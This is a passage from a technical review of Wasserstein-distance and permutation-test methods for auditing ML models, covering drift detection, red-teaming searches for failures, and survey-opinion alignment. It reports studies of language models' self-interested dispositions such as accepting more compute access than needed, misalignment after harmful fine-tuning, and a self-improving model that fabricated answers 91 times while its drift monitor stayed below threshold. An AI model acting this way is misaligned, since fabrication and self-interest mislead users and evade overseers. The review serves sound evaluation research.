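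*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a permutation test to compare replies to an original prompt with replies to an altered one. It warns that the test can detect only differences that appear in the chosen similarity scores. If an embedding places "withhold the drug" close to "administer the drug", a high p-value may result from the embedding rather than from similar behavior by the models.

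### What to shuffle

Shuffling the labels requires that they be interchangeable if the models are the same, which may not hold when several outputs share a prompt. Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 50 prompts 20 times. Replies to a question about tax resemble each other more than they resemble replies about cooking. The tester should therefore pool the 40 replies to each prompt separately, split them randomly into two groups of 20, and add up the distances between the groups across the 50 prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses this design to check whether the model behind an online service has changed. It uses the energy distance, which compares the average distance between two samples with the average distance within them, but the same shuffling works with a Wasserstein distance.

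Pooling all 2,000 replies and shuffling them freely would give the two groups different mixes of prompts. This would inflate the distances between shuffled groups, so the test could miss real changes.

If the chatbots answered different prompts drawn from the same source, the tester should shuffle whole prompts, keeping the 20 replies to each prompt together. Shuffling single replies would treat 20 similar replies as independent evidence. The shuffled distances would then be too small, and the test would raise false alarms.

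When the distribution is over causes, such as darkness levels, the tester pools the failures from all levels and shuffles them between the two models. Each failure keeps its level and, if it was importance-sampled, its weight. This works only if the tester used the same search distribution for both models. Otherwise, the samples would differ even if the models were the same.

Repeated tests need a correction, because a weekly test at the 0.05 level raises two or three false alarms a year on average even if nothing changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* corrects for this by combining the sequence of p-values into e-values, which measure the evidence accumulated since the first test.

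### A threshold from the model's distance to itself

In *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) tested YNet, a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will go, on drone footage of a university campus. Mirroring or resizing the scene should mirror or resize the predictions and change nothing else. But YNet's predictions are random and never match exactly, so the researchers needed to decide when two sets of predicted paths count as different.

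Under their Wasserstein violation criterion, YNet first runs eight times on the original scene, predicting 20 paths each time. The mean and standard deviation of the Wasserstein distances between all 28 pairs of runs show how much the predictions vary by chance. YNet then runs once on the altered scene. The criterion compares this run with each of the eight original runs, after applying the same alteration to the original paths, and counts a violation whenever a z-test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less.

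| Change to the scene | Violations, 4.8-second forecasts | Violations, 30-second forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical mirroring | 61.0% | 33.6% |
| Horizontal mirroring | 61.9% | 33.6% |
| Resizing | 71.1% | 44.1% |

A similar test based on the predictions' average distance from the pedestrian's true path gave rates of 65% to 76% for short forecasts and 37% to 48% for long ones. The main advantage of the Wasserstein criterion is that it gives similar rates without requiring the true path.

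The baseline distances have the same bias as the distances being tested, because every run contains 20 paths. The z-test is less sound. It assumes that the distances follow a bell curve, and the 28 distances are not independent because each run appears in seven of them. All eight comparisons also share one run on the altered scene, so a single unusual prediction can produce several violations. A simple check, which Spieker and colleagues do not report, would be to run YNet a ninth time on the original scene and see whether the violation rate is about 5%.

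### Robotic fish and 100,000 shuffles

In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) used the Wasserstein distance to judge four computer models of how guppies swim. For each model, they trained a robotic fish in simulation to lead a simulated guppy to randomly placed goals. They then tested how well the robot led simulated and live guppies back and forth between two fixed goals. They compared the number of goals reached in 18 simulated and 18 real trials of 15 minutes each.

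| Fish model | Mean goals, simulated | Mean goals, real | $W_1$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 | 44.5 to 56.6 |
| Distance zones | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 | 31.3 to 37.9 |
| Social forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 | 21.2 to 38.6 |
| Neural network | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 to 11.0 |

For the first three models, $W_1$ is almost exactly the difference between the means. For the neural network, the means differ by only about one goal, but $W_1$ is 7.8 because live guppies varied much more than simulated ones.

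Hocke and colleagues ran a permutation test with 100,000 shuffles of the labels "simulated" and "real". All four differences were significant, with p-values below 0.01. When they compared the fish models with one another in simulation, they applied the Holm correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter when there are several tests.

The intervals in the table come from an ordinary bootstrap with 5,000 resamples. This method is probably adequate for the zone model, because every simulated trial reached more goals than every real one, so $W_1$ equals the difference between the means, which has no kink. It is more doubtful for the neural network, whose simulated and real results overlap. The bias is visible in a separate comparison between simulations, where the median bootstrap distance between a model and itself was as high as 1.22 goals, although the true distance is zero.

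Hocke and colleagues also compared nine measurements that the camera recorded 25 times a second, such as swimming speed. Each trial provides 22,500 values per measurement, but these are far from independent, because a fish's speed at one moment is close to its speed a fraction of a second later. They therefore computed a distance between each simulated trial and each real one, and reported the median of the resulting 18-by-18 table. They calculated the confidence interval with a two-way cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole rows and columns of the table and so keeps each trial intact.

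This median would be above zero even for a perfect simulator, because individual fish differ. The median can rank the four models, but comparing real trials with each other would show how much of the distance comes from ordinary variation between fish.

### The October 2026 instrument for disposition drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the most thorough account of noise in the three designs. Its measure is the change in the aligned rate, the percentage of answers that another language model classifies as aligned. This is not a Wasserstein distance, but with only two outcomes and a ground cost of 1 between them, $W_1$ would be the absolute value of this change.

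The instrument has six wordings of each of 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more computer access than its task needs. Answers to different wordings of a question are correlated, so Kaplan computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions 10,000 times.

For the null test, 40 versions and settings of two open models answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. The measured difference in self-interest was typically about 3 percentage points. Its 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in 1 of 40 cases for questions about accepting human oversight and in none of the 40 for harmful requests.

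Kaplan also reports the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this threshold ranges from about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on to about 11 for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving the threshold requires four times as many questions. Knowing the threshold helps readers interpret a result of "no drift". After fine-tuning on medical advice that was 75% harmful, Qwen's aligned rate with reasoning on was 1.2 points lower than after fine-tuning on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30.4 points lower.

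A null test accounts only for the sources of noise that vary within the test. For example, readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and a null test comparing two sets of answers from the same server would not include that variation.

A tester can run the same null test on a Wasserstein distance, but should check the p-values rather than the average. Differences in aligned rate between identical models can be positive or negative and should average zero, whereas Wasserstein distances between samples from identical models are never negative and average well above zero. The tester should run the full permutation test on many pairs of samples from the same model and check that about 5% of the p-values are below 0.05. If far more are, the test is probably treating related outputs as independent.

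## A study of failures before and after fine-tuning

Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, made an early attempt to measure how fine-tuning moves a model's failures. They searched six models for failures, fine-tuned each one to reduce its most prominent failure, searched again and computed Wasserstein distances between the results. The fine-tuning reduced some failures, but the distances are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the ground cost and several values are larger than the obvious costs allow.

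### The search for failures

Sagar and colleagues score a model's output $y$ and the output a person wanted, $y_{\text{human}}$, with a scoring function $m$. The model fails under conditions $C$ if the discrepancy $\Delta$ between the two scores exceeds a threshold:

$$\Delta\big(m(y_{\text{human}}),\, m(y)\ \big|\ C\big) > \epsilon.$$

An image classifier fails when it gives a wrong label. Summaries and generated pictures vary in quality, so the search uses graded rewards for them.

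| Models | Actions | Number of actions | What earns the search a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNet50 and EfficientNetV2 (image classifiers) | Five levels each of rotation, darkness and saturation | 125 | A confident wrong label |
| BART and T5 (text summarizers) | Edits to the text, such as adding misspellings or changing verb tenses | 16 | A long summary that shares little wording with a human one |
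| Stable Diffusion v1-4 (image generator) | Three attributes, three professions and three places to insert in a prompt | 27 | Human ratings of bias and quality, or a poor match between prompt and picture |

The search is a deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the total reward to expect from each action. This estimate is the Q-value. For an input $s$ and an action $a$ that turns it into $s'$, the ideal Q-values satisfy

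$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. A neural network estimates the Q-values because there are too many inputs to list in a table. The search begins with random actions and gradually favours those with high Q-values, but its exploration parameter never falls below 0.6, so most of its training actions are random.

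A broad version of the search can jump to any combination of changes. A fine version moves in small steps from a chosen starting point and loses five points per step, which favors reaching a failure quickly. With ResNet, the fine search made large changes in darkness and only small ones in rotation and saturation.

The classifier reward affects which failures the search prefers. If $s$ is now the classifier's confidence in its chosen label, a wrong label earns

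$$K \ln \frac{s}{1 - s + \text{const}},$$

and a correct label earns −1. With $K = 1$ and a negligible constant, a wrong label at 20% confidence earns −1.39, which is worse than the reward for a correct label. The search therefore learns to look for confident mistakes and may steer away from conditions that merely confuse the classifier.

Sagar and colleagues report that the deep Q-network finds more failures than simpler searches do. For AlexNet, it has a count of 499, compared with at most 44 for the other searches. These counts probably cover only the action with the most failures. AlexNet mislabels 43% of ordinary test images, so a random search should find hundreds of failures in 1,000 attempts, but its count is 33. If so, the deep Q-network's high count reflects how often it repeated one action, which is useful for finding a weakness but not for estimating how common that weakness is.

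### From Q-values to probabilities

To turn Q-values into a distribution over actions, Sagar and colleagues use the softmax function:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

They describe the result as the relative likelihood that each action is the best choice. They average it over repeated visits and plot it as a "failure landscape", in which a point's colour shows the mean probability and a larger point means the probability varied less.

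This differs from the failure distribution defined earlier because it depends on the size of the reward for a failure. In the darkness example, the original vision model had failure probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.01 at the five levels. If every test is a single step, each Q-value is the expected reward at that level.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
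| True failure distribution | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Softmax, 1 point per failure | 0.196 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| Softmax, 100 points per failure | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.967 | 0.007 |

If fine-tuning swaps the failure probabilities at levels 2 and 3, the true failure distribution changes from $P$ to $Q_1$ and the true $W_1$ is 0.4. The $W_1$ between the softmax distributions is 0.008 with 1 point per failure and 0.95 with 100 points. The constant $K$ in the classifier reward has the same effect as the number of points, so changing it would change the distances even if the classifier stayed the same. Dividing each failure probability by the sum of them all would have avoided this problem.

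### Barycenters as a summary

People can't easily read a plot of a distribution over many factors, so Sagar and colleagues also summarize a region of the landscape by its Wasserstein barycenter. This is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to a given set of distributions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$:

$$\arg\min_{\mu}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, W^2(\mu_i, \mu),$$

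where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. A barycenter averages positions, whereas an ordinary average mixes probabilities. If one model always fails at darkness level 0 and another at level 4, the ordinary average of their distributions has half its probability at each end. Their $W_2$ barycenter has all its probability at level 2.

In the study, each $\mu_i$ appears to be a single action, and the barycenter is a single point on the plot. If the ground cost is the straight-line distance, the calculation is simple. The squared distance between two point masses at $x_i$ and $z$ is $\lVert x_i - z \rVert^2$, and the weighted sum is smallest at

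$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i\, x_i,$$

the centre of gravity of the actions. This is a reasonable summary of one compact cluster of failures. With two clusters, the centre can land on a condition under which the model works perfectly. It also makes no sense for unordered words. Stable Diffusion's three professions are numbered scientist, artist and professor, so the average of a scientist and a professor would be an artist.

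### Distances for the image classifiers

Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of each classifier, to use the image features the model had already learned. They kept the learning rate low to avoid disturbing the rest of the landscape. Failures at EfficientNet's worst action became less frequent, although smaller peaks appeared at other actions. They computed Wasserstein distances between the landscapes before and after fine-tuning, at different radii from the most probable failure, to see how far the effect spread.

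The paper gives two rows of distances for each classifier, labelled "pre-trained" and "fine-tuned". Since every distance compares two landscapes, the labels probably indicate which model's most probable failure is at the centre. The last row below gives the largest possible distance if each change of one level counts as 1.

| Classifier and centre | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 | Radius 5 |
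|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pre-trained | 3.08 | 5.37 | 5.54 | 0.166 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, fine-tuned | 7.922 | 1.309 | 1.948 | 0.613 | 0.009 |
| ResNet, pre-trained | 7.02 | 9.91 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, fine-tuned | 13.99 | 2.69 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.315 |
| EfficientNet, pre-trained | 3.400 | 0.015 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.141 |
| EfficientNet, fine-tuned | 8.49 | 0.029 | 0.082 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
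| Largest possible with unit steps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Sagar and colleagues read these numbers as a rise followed by a fall, and conclude that fine-tuning affects actions near the original failure more than distant ones. They add that the pattern is weaker in EfficientNet, whose failures are highly localized. But the rise appears only in the pre-trained rows for AlexNet and ResNet. In the other four rows, the distance is largest at radius 1 and much smaller at radius 2.

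A bigger problem is that some of the reported distances are impossibly large. Two actions within a radius $r$ of the same centre can be at most $2r$ apart, so no Wasserstein distance inside that region can exceed $2r$. All six distances at radius 1 exceed this limit, as do two at radius 2. ResNet's distance of 13.99 is too large even for the whole 5-by-5-by-5 grid, whose opposite corners are 12 apart when measured in steps along the axes and 6.93 apart in a straight line.

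The ground cost may have used the original units, in which one step is 5 degrees of rotation, 0.1 of darkness or 0.05 of saturation. Two actions one step from the centre are then at most 10 units apart, so 13.99 is still impossible. Squaring the cost without taking the root afterwards would raise this limit to 100, which is high enough for every number in the table. But one step of rotation would then add $5^2 = 25$ to the distance, and going from the lightest level to the darkest would add $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Darkness would barely affect the distance, although it was the factor the fine search used most to make ResNet fail.

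Alternatively, the calculation may have used Q-values instead of probabilities, or the probabilities in each region may not have added up to 1. The usual limit would not apply in either case. The paper doesn't state the ground cost, the order $p$ or any rescaling, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Sagar's website lists the code as released, and the call to the distance function would be the first thing to check.

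Even the comparison between radii is uncertain. AlexNet's pre-trained row lists distances of 5.54 at radius 3 and 0.07 at radius 5. With unit steps, a distance of 0.07 means at most 7% of the probability moved. In a region at most 6 steps across, a distance of 5.54 means at least 92% moved. If the larger region includes the smaller one, both can be true only if the smaller region holds less than 8% of the larger one's probability, even though it contains the most probable failure. The numbers are easier to reconcile if each radius covers only the actions exactly that far from the centre, but the paper doesn't specify whether it does.

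### Distances for text and image generation

For the other three models, Sagar and colleagues report one distance each. They explain that the radius method does not suit language and generative models, whose actions are neither continuous nor correlated. This is a good reason to drop the radius, but a single Wasserstein distance still needs a ground cost. If they numbered the 16 text edits and used the differences between the numbers as the ground cost, the result would depend on the arbitrary order of the list, as with the prompt rewrites discussed earlier.

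The reported distances are tiny, even though the most prominent failure changed in all three models. If any two different actions are at least 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance $W$ is at least as large as the total variation distance, so at most a share $W$ of the probability moved. That can lower the probability of the previously most prominent failure by at most $W$ and raise that of the new one by at most $W$. Their probabilities therefore differed by at most $2W$ before fine-tuning.

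| Model | Distance | Main failure before | Main failure after | Largest possible original lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.00089 | Deleting a random word | Repeating a random word | 0.18 percentage points |
| T5 | 0.00248 | Repeating a random word | Removing punctuation | 0.50 percentage points |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.00134 | Distinctive artist in a research center | Distinctive scientist in a corporate office | 0.27 percentage points |

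The two leading failures may therefore have been almost tied in each model, and fine-tuning may have barely changed the failure landscape. If so, the change in which failure leads means very little.

This is hard to reconcile with the rewards. The search's total reward fell from 13,584.5 to −10,077 for BART and from 115,317 to −276,394 for T5, which Sagar and colleagues interpret as a sign of better summaries. Their printed reward for the broad search multiplies the summary's length by one minus BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared wording. That product can't be negative, so these totals must include some other penalty. Rewards can fall for every edit without changing the shares, but changes this large would probably change the softmax probabilities noticeably.

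The mistake described earlier, passing probabilities to a function that expects samples, would also produce tiny distances. Suppose, for example, that BART's main failure had a probability of 0.30 before fine-tuning, a different edit had 0.29 afterwards, and the other 15 edits shared the rest equally each time. With a ground cost of 1 for every change, the true distance is 0.25. The mistaken call returns 0.00125, which is in the same range as the three reported distances. A nearly flat softmax or a ground cost much smaller than 1 could give similar values, so this doesn't prove that Sagar and colleagues made the mistake.

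Direct counts are better evidence that the fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion worked, because they don't depend on a ground cost. Sagar and colleagues trained the model on pictures from another image generator, DALL·E 3, with equal numbers of men and women. The ratio of men to women in its pictures fell from 1.65 to 1.16, and the number of pictures in which people could not easily judge the person's gender fell by 43%.

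### The missing noise baseline

The paper does not report a distance between two searches of the same unmodified model. Two such searches would differ by chance, because each starts with different network weights, sees different inputs and takes different random actions. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether 0.00248 is a large shift or smaller than the chance difference between two searches.

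Sagar and colleagues also compared two versions of the Stable Diffusion search, one trained with human ratings and the other with automatic scores from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. They measured a Wasserstein distance of 0.0011 between the resulting distributions and called it a close match. The distance between BART's failures before and after fine-tuning is smaller, at 0.00089, yet they present it as a measure of how far the failures shifted. The two comparisons may use different units, but readers have no other scale for judging the distances.

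A baseline would require training the search several times on the original model and several times on the fine-tuned one. If the distances between the two groups were no larger than the distances within each group, the search could not detect the effect of fine-tuning.

### Three searches of the same image generator

A follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, October 2024), shows how much the result depends on the search. It applied three reinforcement-learning algorithms to Stable Diffusion: the deep Q-network, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C).

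| Search algorithm | Highest count for one action | Entropy | Failure with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 812 | 1.67 | (1, 0, 3) |
| PPO | 26 | 5.95 | (1, 1, 1) |
| A2C | 47 | 5.60 | (3, 0, 3) |

The three numbers in the last column stand for an attribute, a profession and a place. Entropy measures how widely a search spreads its actions. If the unit is bits, as the values in the first paper imply, the deep Q-network's entropy is about that of an even choice among three combinations, and PPO's is that of an even choice among 62.

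The deep Q-network, PPO and A2C all searched the same image generator, but they would give very different "failure distributions". Sagar and colleagues conclude that the deep Q-network is good for finding one failure quickly and that PPO and A2C are better for finding many kinds. Neither kind of search is guaranteed to find failures in their true proportions. If a tester used the deep Q-network before fine-tuning and PPO afterwards, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of failures would be large even if fine-tuning had not changed the generator.

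The follow-up also uses GPT-4o to automate writing the prompts and scoring how badly each picture matches its prompt. The number of different words in the prompts rises from 61 to 1,310. This wider range makes the results less dependent on 21 handwritten templates, but the failures now also depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

### Screening the actions

To limit the number of combinations, the follow-up first screens out words that rarely lead to failures. The program tries the combinations of words on a random sample of prompts and adds each reward to the total of every word in the combination. It then drops the words whose totals are below average.

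The appendix lists 64 combinations as the set before screening and 900 as the set after it, but the labels are probably swapped. Every word on the short list also appears on the long one, and none of the three best failures uses a number above 3, although the long list has nine or ten words in each category.

Screening by total reward can discard the worst failure, which is the combination with the highest reward. Suppose a program tests ten professions in ten places. Nine of the professions get a reward of 2 in every place, and the tenth gets 1 in nine places and 5 in the last. The tenth profession's total is 14, while each of the others totals 20, so the program drops it, along with the combination that has a reward of 5.

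Screening can also hide failures that fine-tuning creates. If the tester chooses the words with the original model, the second distribution will omit any new failures among the discarded words, and the distance could be small for that reason. Screening the words with both models and keeping every word that passes for either one would reduce this risk.

The follow-up repeats the barycenter formula but reports no Wasserstein distances. *RoboMD*, the later robotics work by Sagar and colleagues, also uses a softmax over a search policy's outputs when the actions are known in advance. Its main comparison of fine-tuning methods uses accuracy, mean squared error and chi-square error instead of a Wasserstein distance.

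### Counting failures directly

Testing every action on the same inputs would have avoided most of these problems in the 2024 study. Applying all 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation to 1,000 images would require 125,000 tests. Sagar and colleagues report that random search on a desktop computer, apparently for 1,000 steps, took 10.3 seconds with AlexNet, 25.6 with ResNet and 288.1 with EfficientNet. At those speeds, the full set of tests would take about 21 minutes with AlexNet, 53 minutes with ResNet and 10 hours with EfficientNet. Testing BART with 16 edits to each of 1,000 articles would take a little over an hour.

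These tests would give the failure rate and the failure distribution without a softmax. For the noise baseline, the tester could randomly choose images and swap the labels "before" and "after" on all 125 results for each one.

A learned search becomes more attractive as the action set grows. Sagar and colleagues timed theirs on sets of up to 15,625 actions and found that the time did not grow exponentially with the number of actions. The advantage is modest, because the time needed to test every action grows only in proportion to their number. They timed the search for failures, not the calculation of a Wasserstein distance. Still, testing 15,625 actions on 1,000 images each would take about 52 days with EfficientNet on the same computer. A search could find serious failures much sooner, but a run of 5,000 steps would leave at least 68% of the actions untried, and the softmax would still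 assign them probabilities.

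## Published uses on language models, vehicles and robots

Besides the penalty on tokens described earlier, researchers have applied Wasserstein distances to sentiment scores, survey answers, whole replies and driving data. The ground cost is easiest to justify for scores on a line and hardest for whole replies. Several of the studies also have weaknesses unrelated to the ground cost, such as a missing baseline.

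### Sentiment scores and the choice of threshold

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, tested whether a language model writes more positively about some people than about others. They had GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) write 1,000 continuations of an opening about a friend who is a baker, and another 1,000 with an accountant in place of the baker. Google's sentiment classifier rated the texts about bakers as more positive, and the $W_1$ distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

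A common fairness rule, demographic parity, requires the same share of texts to score above a threshold $\tau$ for both groups. But the result depends on $\tau$, which a developer may not know during training. Huang and colleagues therefore average the difference over all thresholds, which gives

$$W_1(P,Q) = \int_0^1 \big|\Pr(S_P > \tau) - \Pr(S_Q > \tau)\big|\, d\tau,$$

where $S_P$ and $S_Q$ are scores from the two groups. This is the formula for points on a line, with an integral in place of the sum. At a random threshold, the shares for bakers and accountants differ by 13 percentage points on average. The difference at a particular threshold can be much larger. A gap of 65 points over a fifth of the range, and none elsewhere, would also give 0.13.

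Sampling noise can't explain the result, because two samples of 1,000 scores from the same distribution would be less than 0.02 apart on average. The classifier might explain some of it. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found systematic race and gender biases across more than 200 sentiment systems. If a classifier gives lower scores to any text containing the word "accountant", the distance will be above zero even if GPT-2 generates the same stories about both professions.

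For larger tests, Huang and colleagues define two averages. The individual metric compares every pair of occupations within each sentence template and averages the distances. The group metric pools each occupation's scores across templates, compares each pool with the pool for all occupations, and averages those distances. Pooling can hide biases that cancel out. If texts about bakers score 0.6 and texts about accountants 0.4 in one template, and the reverse in another, the group metric is 0 but the individual metric is 0.2.

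Either average can also hide one badly treated group. If a model treats nine countries alike and the tenth is 0.13 away from them, the individual metric is 0.026 and the group metric is 0.023. Reporting the largest distance as well would solve this. A report should also include the average scores, because $W_1$ doesn't show which group has the more positive texts. (The next section discusses stochastic dominance, which does have a direction, in a ranking of models by toxicity.)

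Training on $W_1$ itself would have required sampling thousands of continuations at every step, which would have taken too much computation, so Huang and colleagues instead penalized differences between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. This improved the fairness metrics and kept text quality comparable. However, too strong a penalty can make a model ignore the occupation altogether. Its $W_1$ would then be close to zero, but its texts would no longer fit the prompt.

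### The alignment score for survey answers

Answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" also lie on a line. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and used $W_1$ to compare nine language models with demographic groups in the United States. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, explain the appeal of $W_1$ over KL and Jensen–Shannon: a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" costs less than a move to "strongly disagree". They add that the resulting alignment score has become the standard in the field:

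$$A = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big(1 - \frac{W_1(P_q, H_q)}{n - 1}\Big).$$

Here $P_q$ and $H_q$ are the model's and the people's answers to question $q$, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of questions, and $n$ is the number of options. If the model's probabilities are (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and the people's shares are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), then $W_1$ is 0.3 steps and the score for the question is $1 - 0.3/3 = 0.9$.

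Dividing by $n-1$ makes a one-step difference count as 1/3 on a four-point scale but 1/9 on a ten-point scale, so the average depends on the mix of questions. Answers such as "don't know" have no position on the scale, so the analyst must leave them out or choose a distance for them.

A high score can also be misleading. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked the open model OLMo-3.1-32B to state what percentage of people would choose each answer, without naming a country. They compared its percentages with the answers of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, an international poll. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues found that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, so nearly even percentages match them well. The table includes the score for giving every option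 the same probability.

| Alignment score with | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Gain | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.092 |

Mongolia and the United States have almost the same score, but OLMo closes 46% of the gap between equal probabilities and a perfect score for the United States, compared with 18% for Mongolia and 7% for Myanmar. An alignment score is hard to interpret without the equal-probabilities baseline.

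### Fine-tuning on the worst-matched groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three open models with World Values Survey respondents from the United States, Poland and China. They defined 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and had each model answer as a member of each group. They then compared the answers using the normalized distance $W_1/(n-1)$, where lower is better.

The researchers expected each model to best match respondents from its home country, but none did. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B had a distance of 0.436 from Chinese respondents, the largest of any model-country pair. On a four-point scale, that is an average shift of 1.3 steps. This is weak evidence about the effect of a model's origin, because Qwen3-4B has about a third as many parameters as the American Gemma3-12B and the Polish Bielik-11B.

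Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned the models on the five groups with the largest distances. Fine-tuning Bielik with fewer than 1,200 examples and 15 minutes on one GPU reduced the distance by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But Bielik's worst-matched groups, which had been American, were now all elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude from a breakdown by country that fine-tuning redistributes bias instead of removing it.

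Proving this would require checking whether the distances for the Chinese groups rose. The new list of worst groups would not be enough, because if the five worst groups improve, others take their places even if nothing else has changed.

Some of the five largest distances are probably large partly by chance and would fall in a second measurement even if the model hadn't changed. This affects small groups most. If a group's answers are spread evenly over four options, even a model that matched the group exactly would have an expected distance of about 0.07 from a sample of 30 respondents. Noise of this size can't explain a distance of 0.436, but it can change which groups are among the worst five. Measuring the original model twice, with a different half of the respondents each time, would show how much of the improvement to expect by chance.

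### Total variation and Wasserstein on the same answers

The way a tester obtains a model's answers can matter as much as the distance used. Liu and colleagues compared the percentages a model outputs as text with the probabilities it gives to the option letters when it answers the question itself. When three models answered as typical residents of each country, the most likely answer differed between the two methods for 37% of World Values Survey questions.

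The letter probabilities determine what the model answers, but they concentrate on one or two options. The stated percentages were closer to people's answers, with alignment scores of 0.843 to 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the letter probabilities.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose a weighted average of the two distributions. They judge it by its "net utility", meaning its consistency with the model's behaviour minus its distance from people's answers. Consistency is the share of questions on which a distribution's most likely answer is the one the model would give. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the weighted average was consistent on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages. Its TV from people's answers was slightly larger, at 0.338 compared with 0.288.

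This analysis used TV first and then the normalized Wasserstein distance. When the models answered as members of a group, the weighted average had the highest net utility in 17 of 18 combinations of model and survey under TV, and in 13 under the Wasserstein distance. The choice of distance had a larger effect on the comparison between the two original methods. The stated percentages beat the letter probabilities in six of the 18 combinations under TV and in none under the Wasserstein distance. The results for GPT-4.1 on OpinionQA are an example of this effect.

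| Net utility | Letter probabilities | Stated percentages | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TV | 0.448 | 0.546 | 0.695 |
| With normalized $W_1$ | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.849 |

Liu and colleagues explain that the model's probabilities for the answer letters usually concentrate on an option next to the most popular human answer, so a distance that accounts for the options' order stays small. If people's answers are (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and the model always chooses the second option, the total variation distance is 0.6 but the normalized $W_1$ is only 0.23.

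The definition of net utility adds to the effect. The normalized $W_1$ can never exceed TV, so replacing TV with it makes distance count for less and consistency for more. This favors the letter probabilities, which have a consistency of 100% by definition. In the alignment scores above, where Liu and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance alone, the stated percentages were closer to people's answers for all three models. It is therefore better to report distance and consistency separately.

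The weighted average also moved Mongolia from second to tenth place for OLMo. To check whether such changes are improvements, Liu and colleagues compared alignment scores with the models' accuracy on questions about everyday life in 11 countries. The weighted average had a higher correlation with accuracy than the stated percentages did in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Their p-value of 0.039 treats the 12 results as independent, although all use the same 11 countries.

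### Drift in the embeddings of whole replies

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, use $W_1$ as part of an alarm for AI systems that improve themselves. In their experiments, the language model Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, they computed a Goal Drift Index:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,W_1 + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

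The first term of the index is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and current answers. $W_1$ compares the embeddings of recent answers with a baseline set. The other terms measure changes in format and word frequencies. The revisions stop if the index exceeds 0.44.

Sahoo and colleagues do not specify the ground cost or the size of the baseline set. If the baseline is a single answer, only one transport plan is possible, so $W_1$ is the average distance from that answer to the recent ones and would largely repeat the first term.

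The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements of drift, using only 54 observations from 18 tasks. They did not test the index without $W_1$, nor did they test letting the model revise its answers without the alarm, so the experiments don't show how much the distance contributes. The paper also gives both 27.5% and 91.5% as the share of tasks that converged.

The index seems to be poor at detecting falsehoods. During the truthfulness tasks, the model broke the rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications, but the average index was 0.354, well below the threshold. The average was 0.320 for coding, where the model broke no rules. Separate rule checks detected the violations. An invented date or reference, like a reversed instruction, may hardly move an embedding. But replacing a wrong answer with a correct one can move it a long way, which the index measures as drift.

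### Synthetic biographies and the gender gap

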